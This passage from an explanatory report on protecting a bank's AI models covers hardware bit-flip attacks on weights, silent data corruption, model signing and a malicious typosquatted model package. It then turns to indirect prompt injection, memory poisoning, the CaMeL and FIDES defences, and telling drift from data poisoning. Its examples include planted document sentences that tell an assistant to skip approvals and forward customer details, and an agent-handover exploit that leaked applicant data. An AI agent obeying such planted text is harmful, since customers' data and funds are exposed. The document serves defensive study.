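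For each network and flip, they tried up to 50 placements of the weights in memory and reported the worst result. With one of the exponent flips, trying eight placements was enough to destroy more than 99% of accuracy on average. An attacker therefore had to find a memory cell that would flip the right bit, but didn't have to know which weight was important.

The attacker needed only ordinary user privileges, but had to run programs on the same GPU as the victim, which can happen when cloud customers take turns on one card. The demonstration also relied on software that quickly reused freed memory and on error-correcting memory being off. The researchers found no flips on two other GPUs, an A100 and an RTX 3080, and the flips they did find were not in the right position to ruin models with 32-bit weights. The bank can block this route by running its models on unshared GPUs or on cards that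 keep each customer's data in separate parts of memory.

A classifier that suddenly gets almost everything wrong would be easy to notice, but Lin, Qu and Saileshwar cite other research that used bit flips to plant backdoors, which could go unnoticed for much longer.

### Silent data corruption

Hardware faults also corrupt data without an attacker. *Silent data corruption* is a hardware error that changes a stored or computed value without triggering an alert. It is rare on any one machine, but large AI developers use thousands of machines for months, which makes it more likely that at least one will be affected.

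*Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a Meta analysis that found silent data corruption on about one machine in 1,000. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) quotes a report in which Meta blamed silent corruption for six unplanned interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs. It also quotes Google's estimate that such an event occurred every week or two during Gemini's training.

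*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng et al., 2026) reports 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days for a job on 10,000 GPUs, which is close to Google's estimate. Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible failure, so Meta's count of six interruptions may leave out many events that never stopped the job.

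To measure the effects, Ma and colleagues obtained 15 faulty machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service. They trained identical models on each faulty machine and on a healthy one. Their software always gives the same result on sound hardware, so any difference came from the fault. The largest error in a single training step's update signal was 5.1% of the signal's size. During training from scratch, the weights on faulty machines drifted from the correct ones, but the *training loss*, the measure of error engineers usually watch, was almost the same as on the healthy one.

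Fine-tuning also usually worked on faulty machines. Models from most of them scored about as well as the model from the healthy machine, and their answers differed no more than if the researchers had shuffled the training data differently. But on one machine the loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning on a reading test, and the model scored 0% instead of 91%. The same machine produced normal models for two other tests. Training recovered from similar jumps that occurred earlier on other machines.

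These experiments ran each model entirely on one faulty machine, which makes the effects easier to see than in a job with thousands of healthy machines. They were also short compared with commercial training. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* reports that the harm depends strongly on how stable the training already is, so a fault that does no harm in one job may ruin another.

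Testing hardware before use catches only some faults. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs at ByteDance. Only a quarter of the faults showed up before the GPUs entered service, while 40% appeared around a year later. When the researchers repeated the work that had exposed a fault, some GPUs failed every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million attempts. Ordinary stress tests missed more than 60% of defective GPUs because many faults appeared only with particular operations and input values.

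The symptoms can also look like a software bug. In one case, engineers started ten training runs from the same saved state. Some had sudden jumps in loss at different steps, and others ran normally. A programming error would usually have caused the jump at the same step in every run.

### Error-correcting memory

*Error-correcting memory*, or ECC, stores extra bits that let the hardware detect and repair some bit flips. The simplest error-correcting code stores every bit three times and takes a majority vote, so a 0 is stored as 000. If one copy flips, giving 001, the vote still returns 0. If two copies flip, giving 011, the vote returns 1, and the hardware overwrites the only correct copy. It may record this as a routine repair.

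Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping, independently of the others. The chance that at least two of the three flip is about

3 × (1/1,000,000)² = 3 in a trillion.

The code protects very well against independent accidents, but only because they are unlikely to flip several copies in the same small group. An attacker who can flip two chosen copies defeats it every time.

Real memory uses more efficient codes with the same weakness. Many of them correct one flip in a group of bits and detect two, but Lin, Qu and Saileshwar warn that these codes can miscorrect when more than two bits flip. The researchers also cite an attack that defeated ECC in ordinary computer memory. Each of their own eight flips was the only one in its memory row, so ECC would have corrected them. On the A6000, ECC uses 6.5% of the memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%, which seems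 reasonable on a shared card.

ECC can't detect a wrong calculation. If a faulty GPU adds 2 and 2 and gets 5, the memory stores 5 with valid extra bits. Zheng and colleagues found no relation between the number of errors ECC recorded and the corruption they observed, and concluded that memory protected by ECC was not the source of the incidents they studied. However, Lei and colleagues, also at ByteDance, found one case in which a stored value changed by one bit and ECC did not report it.

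### Repeated computation and checks on stored weights

Repeating a calculation can catch errors that ECC misses. The second run should use a different GPU, because a faulty chip can make the same mistake both times. Repeating every calculation would double the amount of computation, so developers look for checks that require less.

One of these uses the fact that language models spend most of their time multiplying tables of numbers, or matrices. For matrices A and B, and a column of ones written **1**,

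(AB)**1** = A(B**1**).

The left side adds up each row of the product. The right side gets the same totals by adding up the rows of B first, which takes far less computation than multiplying A and B again. If A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), with totals of 41 and 93. If a faulty GPU writes 54 instead of 50, the second row adds up to 97 instead of 93, which reveals the error.

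Rounding complicates this check because low-precision totals rarely match, even on sound hardware. Ma and colleagues found the check unreliable in 2025 and thought recomputation might be the best alternative. Lei and colleagues made it about 10,000 times more sensitive by computing the totals at higher precision. When the totals still disagree, their system repeats the calculation to confirm the fault. It also compares values that training already computes twice to save memory, and this comparison accounted for 12 of its 18 detections. The system slowed training by 0.86%.

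After detecting a fault, a developer can often undo the damage. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) found that repeating the latest training step was effective for models with up to 1.3 billion weights. The study did not test larger models.

Like ECC, the matrix check is designed to catch accidental errors. Someone able to alter the product could change 19 to 15 and 22 to 26, and the first row would still add up to 41. Repeating the computation won't reveal tampered weights if both runs use them, because the results will agree.

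A cryptographic hash of the weights closes that gap if the bank keeps the correct hash somewhere safe. Each check has to hash the copy in the GPU's memory, since a Rowhammer attack leaves the file on disk intact. An hourly check would find any changed bit still present, but the model could give wrong answers for up to an hour before then.

| Check | One random flip in a stored weight | A wrong calculation | Several chosen flips in stored weights |
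|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | Usually corrects it | Misses it | May miss or miscorrect them |
| Repeating the calculation with the same weights | Misses it | Usually detects it | Misses them |
| Hashing the weights in memory | Detects it at the next check | Misses it | Detects them at the next check |

The bank can also send 1,000 fixed test payments through the classifier every hour and compare the scores with those from the day of release. This would quickly reveal a weight that had grown 65,536-fold. It might miss a deliberate change that affected only gift-card payments if the test set included no similar payments.

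### Replacing the whole file

An attacker with access to the bank's storage, or to the place where it downloads models, can replace the whole file instead of flipping individual bits. Encrypting the download doesn't prevent this because, as Sharif points out in a proposal for an internet standard, the encryption stops protecting the model once it arrives.

Signing helps protect model weights. OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, runs a project for signing models of any size or format. It argues that signatures matter because the team that deploys a model is often not the team that trained it. In *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced the first full version, built by staff from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. The tools were still maturing; the package page for a later version, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025),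 labels it "alpha".

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the signing software hashes every file in the model's folder and lists the hashes in a manifest. The publisher signs the manifest, so the signature covers configuration files and scripts as well as weights. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a way to sign models without keeping a signing key for years. The developer or training program proves its identity and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. A log then records the certificate and signature, so a company can see if a rogue employee has signed a model in its name.

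Changing the file format removes another danger. Files in Python's *pickle* format, which many developers have used for weights, can contain instructions that run when someone loads the file, so a malicious one can take over the computer. Newer formats such as *safetensors* store only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them. This prevents the file from running code, but the numbers can still be wrong.

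Safer formats for model weights don't protect against malicious code elsewhere in the package. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. On 7 May, HiddenLayer discovered an imitation called Open-OSS/privacy-filter on the Hugging Face website. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the fake copied the original's description almost word for word. It included a separate script, loader.py, that downloaded and ran a program that steals information from Windows computers.

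The fake package was among the site's most popular at the time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, but adds that these figures were almost certainly inflated. They also don't show how many people ran the script. Popularity is poor evidence of safety because an attacker can fake it. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Hugging Face has since disabled access to the package.

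A signature would have helped only if users knew whose signature to expect. The impostor could have signed the fake package under the name Open-OSS, and the signature would have been valid. The bank should therefore keep a list of approved publishers and reject packages from anyone else. It should also open new packages on a computer with no network connection, where a script like this one couldn't download its malware.

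### What a signature leaves open

A signed model may already have been faulty when its publisher approved it. If poisoned training data planted a backdoor, the publisher will sign the backdoor too. The fine-tuned model that scored 0% in Ma and colleagues' experiment could also have received a valid signature. Red Hat's claim that signing helps prevent model and dataset poisoning is therefore true only of changes made after signing.

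A withdrawn classifier, like an old batch of transactions, still has a valid signature. An intruder could put it back into use, so the release job has to check that the file is the current approved version. If the bank converts the assistant's weights from 16 bits to 8 to save memory, the supplier's signature no longer matches the file, and the bank has to test and sign the converted version itself.

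The bank can make its own signatures more informative by signing the test results together with the hash of the weights that produced them. Anyone who later loads the classifier can then confirm, for example, that these exact weights missed 20% of gift-card frauds in testing.

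## Protecting what a system reads while it runs

Hashing can show that the classifier still runs with the weights the bank tested, but every payment it scores is new, so the bank has no approved copy to compare it with. The assistant is even more exposed because it reads text that customers, suppliers and most of the bank's staff can write.

### Noise and chosen changes

Live inputs often arrive damaged. A camera adds noise, rain blurs a lens, or a payment terminal leaves out a country code. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, tested image classifiers against everyday faults and defined how these differ from attacks. For a classifier f, an image x and its correct label y,

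robustness to corruption = average over corruptions c of P(f(c(x)) = y)

robustness to attack = minimum over changes δ smaller than b of P(f(x + δ) = y).

These are the average case and the worst case again, with the attacker restricted to changes within a small limit b.

An attacker's changes to an input can be tiny and still work because their effects add up, as they do with poisoned training records. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel contains 150,528 numbers. Random noise of one unit in each number would typically move their sum by only about 388, whereas an attacker could move it by 150,528 by shifting them all in the same direction.

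Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, fog and pixelation, at five strengths each to a standard set of test pictures. A network called ResNet-50 made 45% fewer errors than the older AlexNet on clean pictures, but only about 23% fewer on corrupted ones.

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) proposed training a network to produce similar scores for paired images, and claimed record accuracy under attack. Attackers later bypassed this defence, but Hendrycks and Dietterich found it still useful against ordinary faults. In their tests, it made predictions considerably steadier under changes such as a slight tilt or a shift in brightness. They measured whether the prediction stayed the same, so a network that was consistently wrong would also score well.

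Those networks are old, but language models show a similar split. Qi and colleagues point out that training models to refuse harmful requests and filtering their inputs and outputs reduce accidental harm, even though attackers easily get around both.

The bank should therefore test its classifier separately for accidents and attacks. To simulate accidents, it can blank out fields, swap country codes and delay timestamps in copies of real payments, then measure accuracy for each fault. It should keep some faults out of the training data, since earlier research that Hendrycks and Dietterich cite found that training on one kind of blur did not prepare a network for others. To simulate attacks, security testers should search for the most damaging payment a customer could actually make.

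### Three documents that mislead the assistant

Suppose a staff member asks the assistant whether a $7,000 transfer needs a second approval. The bank lowered the threshold from $10,000 to $5,000 last year, so it does. Any of three documents could lead to a wrong answer:

- An outdated policy, still in the folder, gives the threshold as $10,000.
- A fraudster's accomplice uploads a false policy, dated this month, that exempts one supplier from approval.
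- A genuine letter from a supplier includes a planted sentence telling the assistant to say that no approval is needed and to forward a customer's details to an outside address.

| Document | Checks on freshness and accuracy | Control over who can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated policy | An expiry date or regular review removes it | No help, because the right team published it |
| False policy | Unreliable, because the date is recent and the text looks plausible | Blocks it if only the payments team can publish policies |
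| Letter with planted instructions | No help, because the letter is recent and its facts may be right | Helps only if the assistant never reads outsiders' text |

A reviewer who compares every policy with the threshold in the payment system might also catch the false one, but perhaps only after somebody has relied on it. An accuracy check doesn't apply to the planted sentence, because a command is neither true nor false. Source control fails because the bank can't simply exclude letters and emails from outsiders, which staff want the assistant to read.

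Some of these sentences are misleading by accident. A memo that ends "forward this to all branch managers" is addressed to people, but the assistant might act on it.

Kasneci and Kasneci warn that looking up documents can make an answer seem well supported when the evidence is weak or outdated. They recommend showing users the exact passages with their dates, and displaying conflicting sources instead of silently choosing between them. This would work well for the outdated policy, because the staff member would see both thresholds. But showing dates could make the false policy more convincing, because it has the latest one.

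Experiments confirm that instructions hidden in documents and web pages are a serious problem. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants tried to hijack *agents*, AI systems that can take actions such as sending emails or running code. They made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and also met a test of concealment. In total, 8,648 attempts, about 3%, succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model.

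Participants could see the agent's whole conversation, which real attackers usually can't, so these rates may overstate the bank's risk. But attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, 600 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success. In the competition, a model's resistance also depended more on its family and how its developer had trained it than on its general ability, so the bank can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to hijack.

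### Memory that keeps a mistake

The assistant's memory can carry a document's influence into unrelated conversations. If the assistant reads a false policy on Monday and saves the note "transfers to this supplier need no approval", it may still rely on that note on Friday, after someone has deleted the policy. Kasneci and Kasneci describe such notes as "silently authoritative". An honest mistake can last just as long, for example if a staff member mentions an exception for one customer and the assistant saves it as a general rule.

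Kasneci and Kasneci cite 2024 work by Chen and colleagues on altering an agent's behaviour by poisoning its memory or the documents it consults. A later attack, MINJA, needed only ordinary conversations with the agent. According to *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), MINJA's developers claimed to have planted memories in over 95% of attempts and changed the agent's later behaviour in over 70% on most datasets. The paper notes that these tests largely took place under idealised conditions.

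Memory poisoning still often succeeded in later tests. *MemPoison* (2026) evaluated ten agents, which completed 91% to 97% of tasks correctly with clean memories. With poisoned memories and no defences, 55% to 67% of their responses shifted towards what the attacker wanted. A bank that tested its assistant only with a clean memory would not detect this vulnerability. Memories that arrived through tools or other agents did more damage than those from users.

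The effect depends heavily on what people ask later. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) measured the whole sequence, from planting a memory to its influence on a later request:

| Later request | Attacker changes the model's answers | Attacker changes an agent's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Related to the planted memory | 41.0% to 73.9% | 3.0% to 66.0% |
| Unrelated | 0.0% to 1.0% | 0.0% to 5.0% |

Retrieval explains much of the difference. In the tests on actions, the system retrieved the planted memory for 94% to 98% of related requests but only 13% to 18% of unrelated ones. An attacker therefore has to guess what people will ask, which is easy at a bank where staff check approval rules every day.

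*Hidden in Memory* also tested the attack on commercial assistants. The attack planted the intended memory in 24 of 25 attempts each on ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in 22 of 25 on Kimi K2.6. This confirms that planting works outside the laboratory, though the counts don't measure any later harm.

Defences designed for a single conversation may not be enough. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* reports that filters and memory cleaning failed against MINJA because the planted requests looked like reasonable work, such as consulting a different database record. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that existing defences against prompt injection cover memory only partly. It also describes a trade-off in which saving and retrieving notes freely helps an agent with long tasks but gives attackers more opportunities.

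The bank could let notes expire, keep each user's notes separate, and store the source with every note. It should also measure each stage, such as saving and retrieval, separately, as *MemoryDojo* (2026) does in a benchmark of five memory systems. The bank should restrict saving if the assistant saves too many false notes, and change the retrieval rules if it saves few but retrieves them constantly.

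### Two older models of integrity

Computer scientists studied this kind of problem long before language models. In 1977 Kenneth Biba of the MITRE Corporation, an American research organisation, proposed giving every program and every piece of data an integrity level. Write i(s) for the level of program s and i(o) for the level of data o. Under his strict policy,

s may read o only if i(o) ≥ i(s)

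s may write to o only if i(s) ≥ i(o).

A program that releases payments has a high integrity level, so it can't read a customer's email, which has a low one. Programs that do read emails also have a low level, and they can't change the payment policy. Another of Biba's rules stops a low-level program from calling a high-level one to make the change for it. Together, the rules keep low-integrity data from influencing high-integrity data or actions.

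Strict separation would make the assistant nearly useless, since it couldn't both read a customer's email and act on the staff member's request. Biba also described a more flexible policy. A program may read anything, but its level then drops to that of the lowest data it has read:

new i(s) = the smaller of i(s) and i(o).

The assistant could now read the email, but would lose permission to release payments for the rest of the conversation. After an hour of ordinary work, it would probably have lost that permission anyway.

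In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson proposed a model based on business practice. Important data may change only through approved procedures, and each person may run only the procedures assigned to them. A sensitive change needs more than one person, and a log records what happened. A procedure must validate or reject any data from outside.

Under Clark and Wilson's model, a new approval threshold at the bank would have to go through a publishing procedure in which a second person confirms the figure. This catches an honest editor's mistake, such as typing $50,000 instead of $5,000, and forces a dishonest editor to find an accomplice. Biba's levels stop neither editor, because both have the right to write policies. Clark and Wilson's model also has a weakness, because somebody has to judge whether the approved procedures are sound.

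### How CaMeL and FIDES track trust

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025 and that applies these ideas to agents. CaMeL uses two language models. A *privileged* model reads only the user's request and trusted background information, and writes a short program that lists the steps to take. A *quarantined* model reads untrusted text, for example to summarise an email, but can't take any actions. Text in the email therefore can't add a step to the program.

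Planted text could still corrupt the data that the program's steps use. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives the example of planted text that changes a recipient's address. If the program takes the address from the email, it would run the correct step but send the message to the wrong person. To prevent this, CaMeL attaches a label to every value. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the label records where the value came from and who may read it. Before each action, a policy written in ordinary code checks the labels and allows or denies the action.

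FIDES comes from Microsoft. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, label data as trusted or untrusted and list who may read them. Anything derived from several sources gets the most restrictive combination:

trusted + untrusted = untrusted

readers {A, B, C} + readers {B, C, D} = readers {B, C}.

The first line works like Biba's flexible policy. To keep the agent from losing its rights too quickly, FIDES puts untrusted results into named variables. The *planner*, the model that chooses the actions, sees only a variable's name and can pass the variable on without reading its contents. It can also open the variable, but everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted.

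When the planner needs only one fact from the hidden text, FIDES can have a quarantined model answer a question about the text in a restricted form, such as yes or no. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, too little to contain a planted command, so a policy that refuses whole sentences may still accept it.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a staff member tells the assistant: "Send a summary of Ms Okafor's latest email to her account manager. If she reports a lost card, block it." With FIDES, the request could run as follows:

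| Step | Label on the data | Policy decision |
|---|---|---|
| The planner reads the request | Trusted | Nothing to check |
| It finds the manager's address in the staff directory | Trusted | Allow |
| It fetches the email | Untrusted; the customer's service team may read it | Allow, but hide the text in a variable |
| A quarantined model summarises the email | Untrusted; same readers | Allow, but hide the summary |
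| A quarantined model answers whether she reports a lost card | Untrusted, but only yes or no | Let the planner see the answer |
| The planner sends the summary to the manager | Action and address trusted, summary untrusted | Allow, because the manager is on the service team |
| The planner blocks the card if the answer is yes | Depends on one untrusted bit | Allow, if the bank has accepted that risk |

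Suppose the email contains a planted sentence telling the assistant to send Ms Okafor's account history to an outside address. The planner never reads the sentence, so it won't act on it. If the planner did open the email and then tried to send the history, the policy would block the transfer, because the planner made that decision after reading untrusted text and the outsider isn't a permitted reader.

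The sentence can still affect the quarantined model, which might write a false summary or answer "yes" when no card is missing. The bank can quickly undo a mistaken block, but it shouldn't let a yes-or-no answer release a $7,000 refund, because limiting the model to one bit doesn't limit how much money that bit can release.

In CaMeL, the privileged model would write the whole program in advance, including the instruction to block the card if the answer is yes. The email could then influence which branch the program takes, but couldn't add a new one.

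### What the designs blocked and what they cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates work in an office, a bank, a travel service and the messaging program Slack. It has 97 ordinary tasks, which the researchers paired with planted instructions. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 of the attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. Without policy checks, 21 succeeded against FIDES, because the planner could open the variables and continue. With policy checks, none succeeded against either agent.

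This zero is less impressive than it sounds. The benchmark's automatic scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with checks and 20 against the ordinary agent with checks, but Costa and colleagues reviewed these and decided not to count them. Some were actions that the policy had blocked or deliberately allowed. Others had altered text without changing what the agent did, so an attack that only makes a summary false doesn't count as a success.

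The researchers marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. The bank won't have that advantage, because it doesn't know where the next attack will come from. It should instead base its labels on who can write to each source, which its data inventory records.

Security reduced the number of tasks the agents completed. With no attacks taking place, the results were:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
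|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, with labels and checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with labels and checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered some of the tasks that the ordinary agent lost when the researchers added checks, except in travel. The travel policies allowed many actions even after an agent had read untrusted text, so hiding the text only added complications. Many of the lost banking tasks involved reading a file and following its instructions, which the policy is supposed to prevent. A better model helped with the other lost tasks, and with OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%.

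One banking task succeeded for a poor reason. The agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. It decided that a transaction was suspicious based only on its amount, without opening the hidden description. Its context therefore remained trusted, and the policy allowed the password change.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in 2026 on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share the work. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drop was 13.4 points. The drop may continue to shrink as models get better at planning ahead.

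All the remaining successful attacks exploited the handover between agents. In one demonstration, an agent fetched job applicants' details from a database that contained a planted instruction. A coordinating agent had the details summarised and put the summary in its request to a messaging agent. Although every agent followed CaMeL's rules, the messaging agent treated the whole request, including the untrusted summary, as trusted and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels, after which no attack in the benchmark succeeded.

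The alternative to automatic checks is to ask a person before every important action, but people who see too many requests start approving them without reading. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured the share of AgentDojo tasks an agent could finish without asking. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that needed approval for every important action finished 24.3%, FIDES finished 50.1%, and the researchers' design, Prudentia, which tells the planner what the policies are, finished 59.1%. The researchers counted the actions that would need approval, and no real users took part.

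Prudentia can also ask a user to vouch for a whole document. If an email lists ten tasks, the user approves the email once instead of approving ten actions. But if the user overlooks a planted eleventh task, the agent will treat that task as trusted too.

### Trusted data can be wrong

The outdated policy would pass through both CaMeL and FIDES with a trusted label, because the payments team published it. The assistant would then tell the staff member that a $7,000 transfer needs no second approval. Like provenance records, labels describe where data came from, and neither design checks whether the data are true. Kolluri and colleagues say that their guarantees don't cover a model that misunderstands its task or makes something up. They also assume that the user and the tools are honest.

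Planning in advance can make ordinary errors worse. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw some agents return data for a similar machine or period when they could not find the data requested. The coordinating agent had written its program before seeing the reply, so it sometimes continued with the wrong data. An agent that read each reply might have noticed the mistake. If the bank's assistant asked for March transactions and got February's, a program written in advance could produce a report on the wrong month without any warning. The bank can reduce this risk by making the program compare the dates it requested with the dates it received.

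The tracking also has gaps. A program might set a variable to "normal" and change it to "urgent" only if an email mentions a deadline. If the email doesn't mention one, the variable stays "normal", and CaMeL may still label it trusted even though its value depended on the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their version inherits this flaw. FIDES tracks data that pass directly from one value to another, but not everything an observer could infer from the agent's choice of actions.

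### Filters against attackers who adapt

Detection filters are easier to add to an existing assistant. Some use a classifier to look for planted instructions. Related defences mark untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, or train the model to ignore commands inside documents. Costa and colleagues tested one of the simplest defences, in which the model, before starting work, discards any tools it won't need. This reduced the number of successful attacks from 152 to 20.

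That result came from a fixed set of attacks, but an attacker who knows the defence can design new ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested such attacks. According to Kolluri and colleagues, these attacks broke a combination of two training-based defences in 100% of attempts and got past 12 other defences about as easily.

A fixed test can be misleading. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks against GPT-5.5, and it resisted all of them without CaMeL. They warn against calling it immune, because attackers who adapted their methods in the public competition had found a way past every model tested.

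Filtering is also particularly difficult for a bank's documents, because they contain many legitimate instructions. A filter that removed "Call the customer before releasing the payment" would damage a procedure that staff need. But if the filter lets through anything that resembles an ordinary procedure, an attacker can write instructions that imitate one.

Filters are still worth having, as the bypassed image defence was, because they can remove attacks that people copy from one another and stray sentences that the assistant might mistake for commands. They can also protect the quarantined model's summaries, which CaMeL and FIDES leave exposed. But the bank shouldn't rely on a filter's performance when deciding whether to let the assistant move money. It should enforce that permission with labels and policies, and test the filter both on a fixed set of attacks and with testers who can see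 how it works and revise their attempts.

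## Telling error from attack, and recovering

Suppose the bank's classifier missed 20% of frauds in spring and misses 26% by autumn. Customers may have changed how they shop, an export job may have broken, or somebody may be feeding the classifier false labels. Retraining on the latest records would probably help if customers have changed, but if the labels are false, it would teach the classifier more of what the attacker wants.

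Some drift in the data a system receives is normal. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) distinguishes two kinds. In *virtual drift*, only the inputs change, as when customers buy more in December. In *real drift*, the relationship between inputs and correct answers changes, as when fraudsters switch from electronics to gift cards. Real drift makes some of the classifier's old rules wrong. Virtual drift may not, but it can still set off false alarms and lead to needless retraining.

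### Gradual and abrupt changes

NSA offers a rule of thumb for telling drift from poisoning. Gradual changes are more likely to be drift, while changes that are "abrupt and dramatic in one or more dimensions" are more likely to come from an attempt to compromise the model. NSA reasons that attackers often want to change a model's performance quickly and by a large amount.

The same chapter contains a counterexample in its list of causes of drift, a switch from miles to kilometres. If the payment system starts reporting the distance between a customer's home and the shop in kilometres, every recorded distance rises by 61% overnight without any attack. Korycki and Krawczyk also treat sudden drift as ordinary, with a damaged sensor as their example.

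Attacks can be gradual too. A contractor who relabels 20 gift-card frauds a week as "legitimate" will have relabeled 400 after 20 weeks. The bank's training data contain about 10,000 frauds, so each week's change affects only 0.2% of them.

The rule can also mislead when it is right on average, because accidents are much more common than attacks. Suppose that 20 of the bank's last 1,000 alarms came from attacks, and that 80% of attacks but only 30% of accidents are abrupt:

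| | Abrupt | Gradual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Accidents | 294 | 686 | 980 |
| Total | 310 | 690 | 1,000 |

Of the 310 abrupt alarms, 16 are attacks, or about 5%. The rate is 2% for all alarms and 0.6% for gradual ones, so abruptness is some evidence of an attack. But a team that treated every abrupt alarm as an attack and ignored the gradual ones would be wrong about 19 out of 20 abrupt alarms and would miss a fifth of the attacks. Most abrupt alarms would be attacks only if fewer than about 1.6% of accidents were abrupt.

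Attackers can also read NSA's guidance and adapt to it. If they slowed their attacks until only 20% were abrupt, 1.3% of alarms for abrupt changes would come from attacks, a smaller share than for alarms overall.

Knowing who made a change can help more in identifying an attack than knowing how quickly the data changed. Suppose half of attacks but only 2% of accidents involve an account doing something outside its normal job, and these rates are the same for abrupt and gradual changes. Among the 310 abrupt alarms, about eight attacks and six accidents would show this sign, so about 58% of the abrupt alarms that show it would be attacks.

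### A drift test, step by step

Before the bank can judge a change, it has to notice one. Most drift detectors compare two samples of data, called *windows*, as Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer explain in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (2024). The bank could test whether gift cards make up an unusual share of payments:

1. Take 1,000 payments from the week when the bank approved the classifier (the reference window) and the latest 1,000 (the current window).
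2. Measure the difference. If 30 payments in the reference window and 50 in the current one are for gift cards, the difference is 20.
3. Mix all 2,000 payments, split them at random into two groups of 1,000, and measure the difference again. Repeat this 2,500 times, the number of shuffles that Hinder and colleagues used.
4. Count the shuffles that gave a difference of 20 or more in either direction. There should be about 75, and 75 ÷ 2,500 = 0.03. This is the *p-value*, the chance of seeing such a large difference if nothing had really changed.
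5. Sound the alarm if the p-value is below a threshold chosen in advance.
6. Move the current window forward and repeat.

The bank would investigate at a threshold of 0.05 but not at 0.01. A strict threshold is sensible if the bank tests many fields, because even at 0.01, fifty tests a week would produce a false alarm about every two weeks if nothing had changed.

With a sample as large as 100,000 payments in each window, a rise from 3.0% to 3.3% gives a p-value of about 0.0001, even if the change is too small to matter. The bank therefore also needs to set a minimum size of change worth investigating.

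Testing each field separately can miss changes in how fields relate to each other. If gift-card purchases and night-time purchases each keep their usual share, but all gift-card purchases now happen at night, both tests will pass. Hinder and colleagues used a measure that can detect this kind of change because it compares whole records.

### Choosing the baseline

Suppose the bank's alarm ignores shifts smaller than 5%, and the average payment rises each week by 1% of its original value. If the bank compares each week with the previous one, it never sees a shift of more than 1%, so the alarm never sounds, even though the average payment has risen by 52% after a year. If the bank keeps the first week as a fixed baseline, the alarm sounds after five weeks.

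If a bank retrains its classifier every week while somebody slowly poisons the data, the data behind the current version already contains most of the poison. The bank could easily make the mistake of using that data as the baseline for checking new payments, since it seems like the natural comparison.

Rubinstein and colleagues studied such an attack in *ANTIDOTE* (2009), the network-traffic paper that also presented their median-based defence. Each week, their detector relearned what normal traffic looked like. The simulated attacker added a little junk traffic in the first week and more each week after that. Because the detector had already learned from the earlier junk, each increase looked close to normal. Eventually the detector was much less likely to notice the attack that the junk had prepared for. The researchers called this a "boiling frog" attack.

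A fixed baseline can cause false alarms. If legitimate payments grow by 1% a week because of inflation or a new service, the alarm will sound in week 5 and every week afterwards. The bank could use last week's data to catch sudden changes and a fixed baseline to catch slow ones, and move the fixed baseline only after somebody has explained the shift. An explanation such as "payments have been rising for months" shouldn't be enough, because it would also fit slow poisoning.

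### Drift that a test can't see

Some changes escape a detector however much data it has. Write f(t) for the share of gift-card purchases at time t, and suppose nothing else changes. Hinder and colleagues prove that a two-window detector misses the change if

average of f over the first window = average of f over the second window

for every pair of windows that the detector compares.

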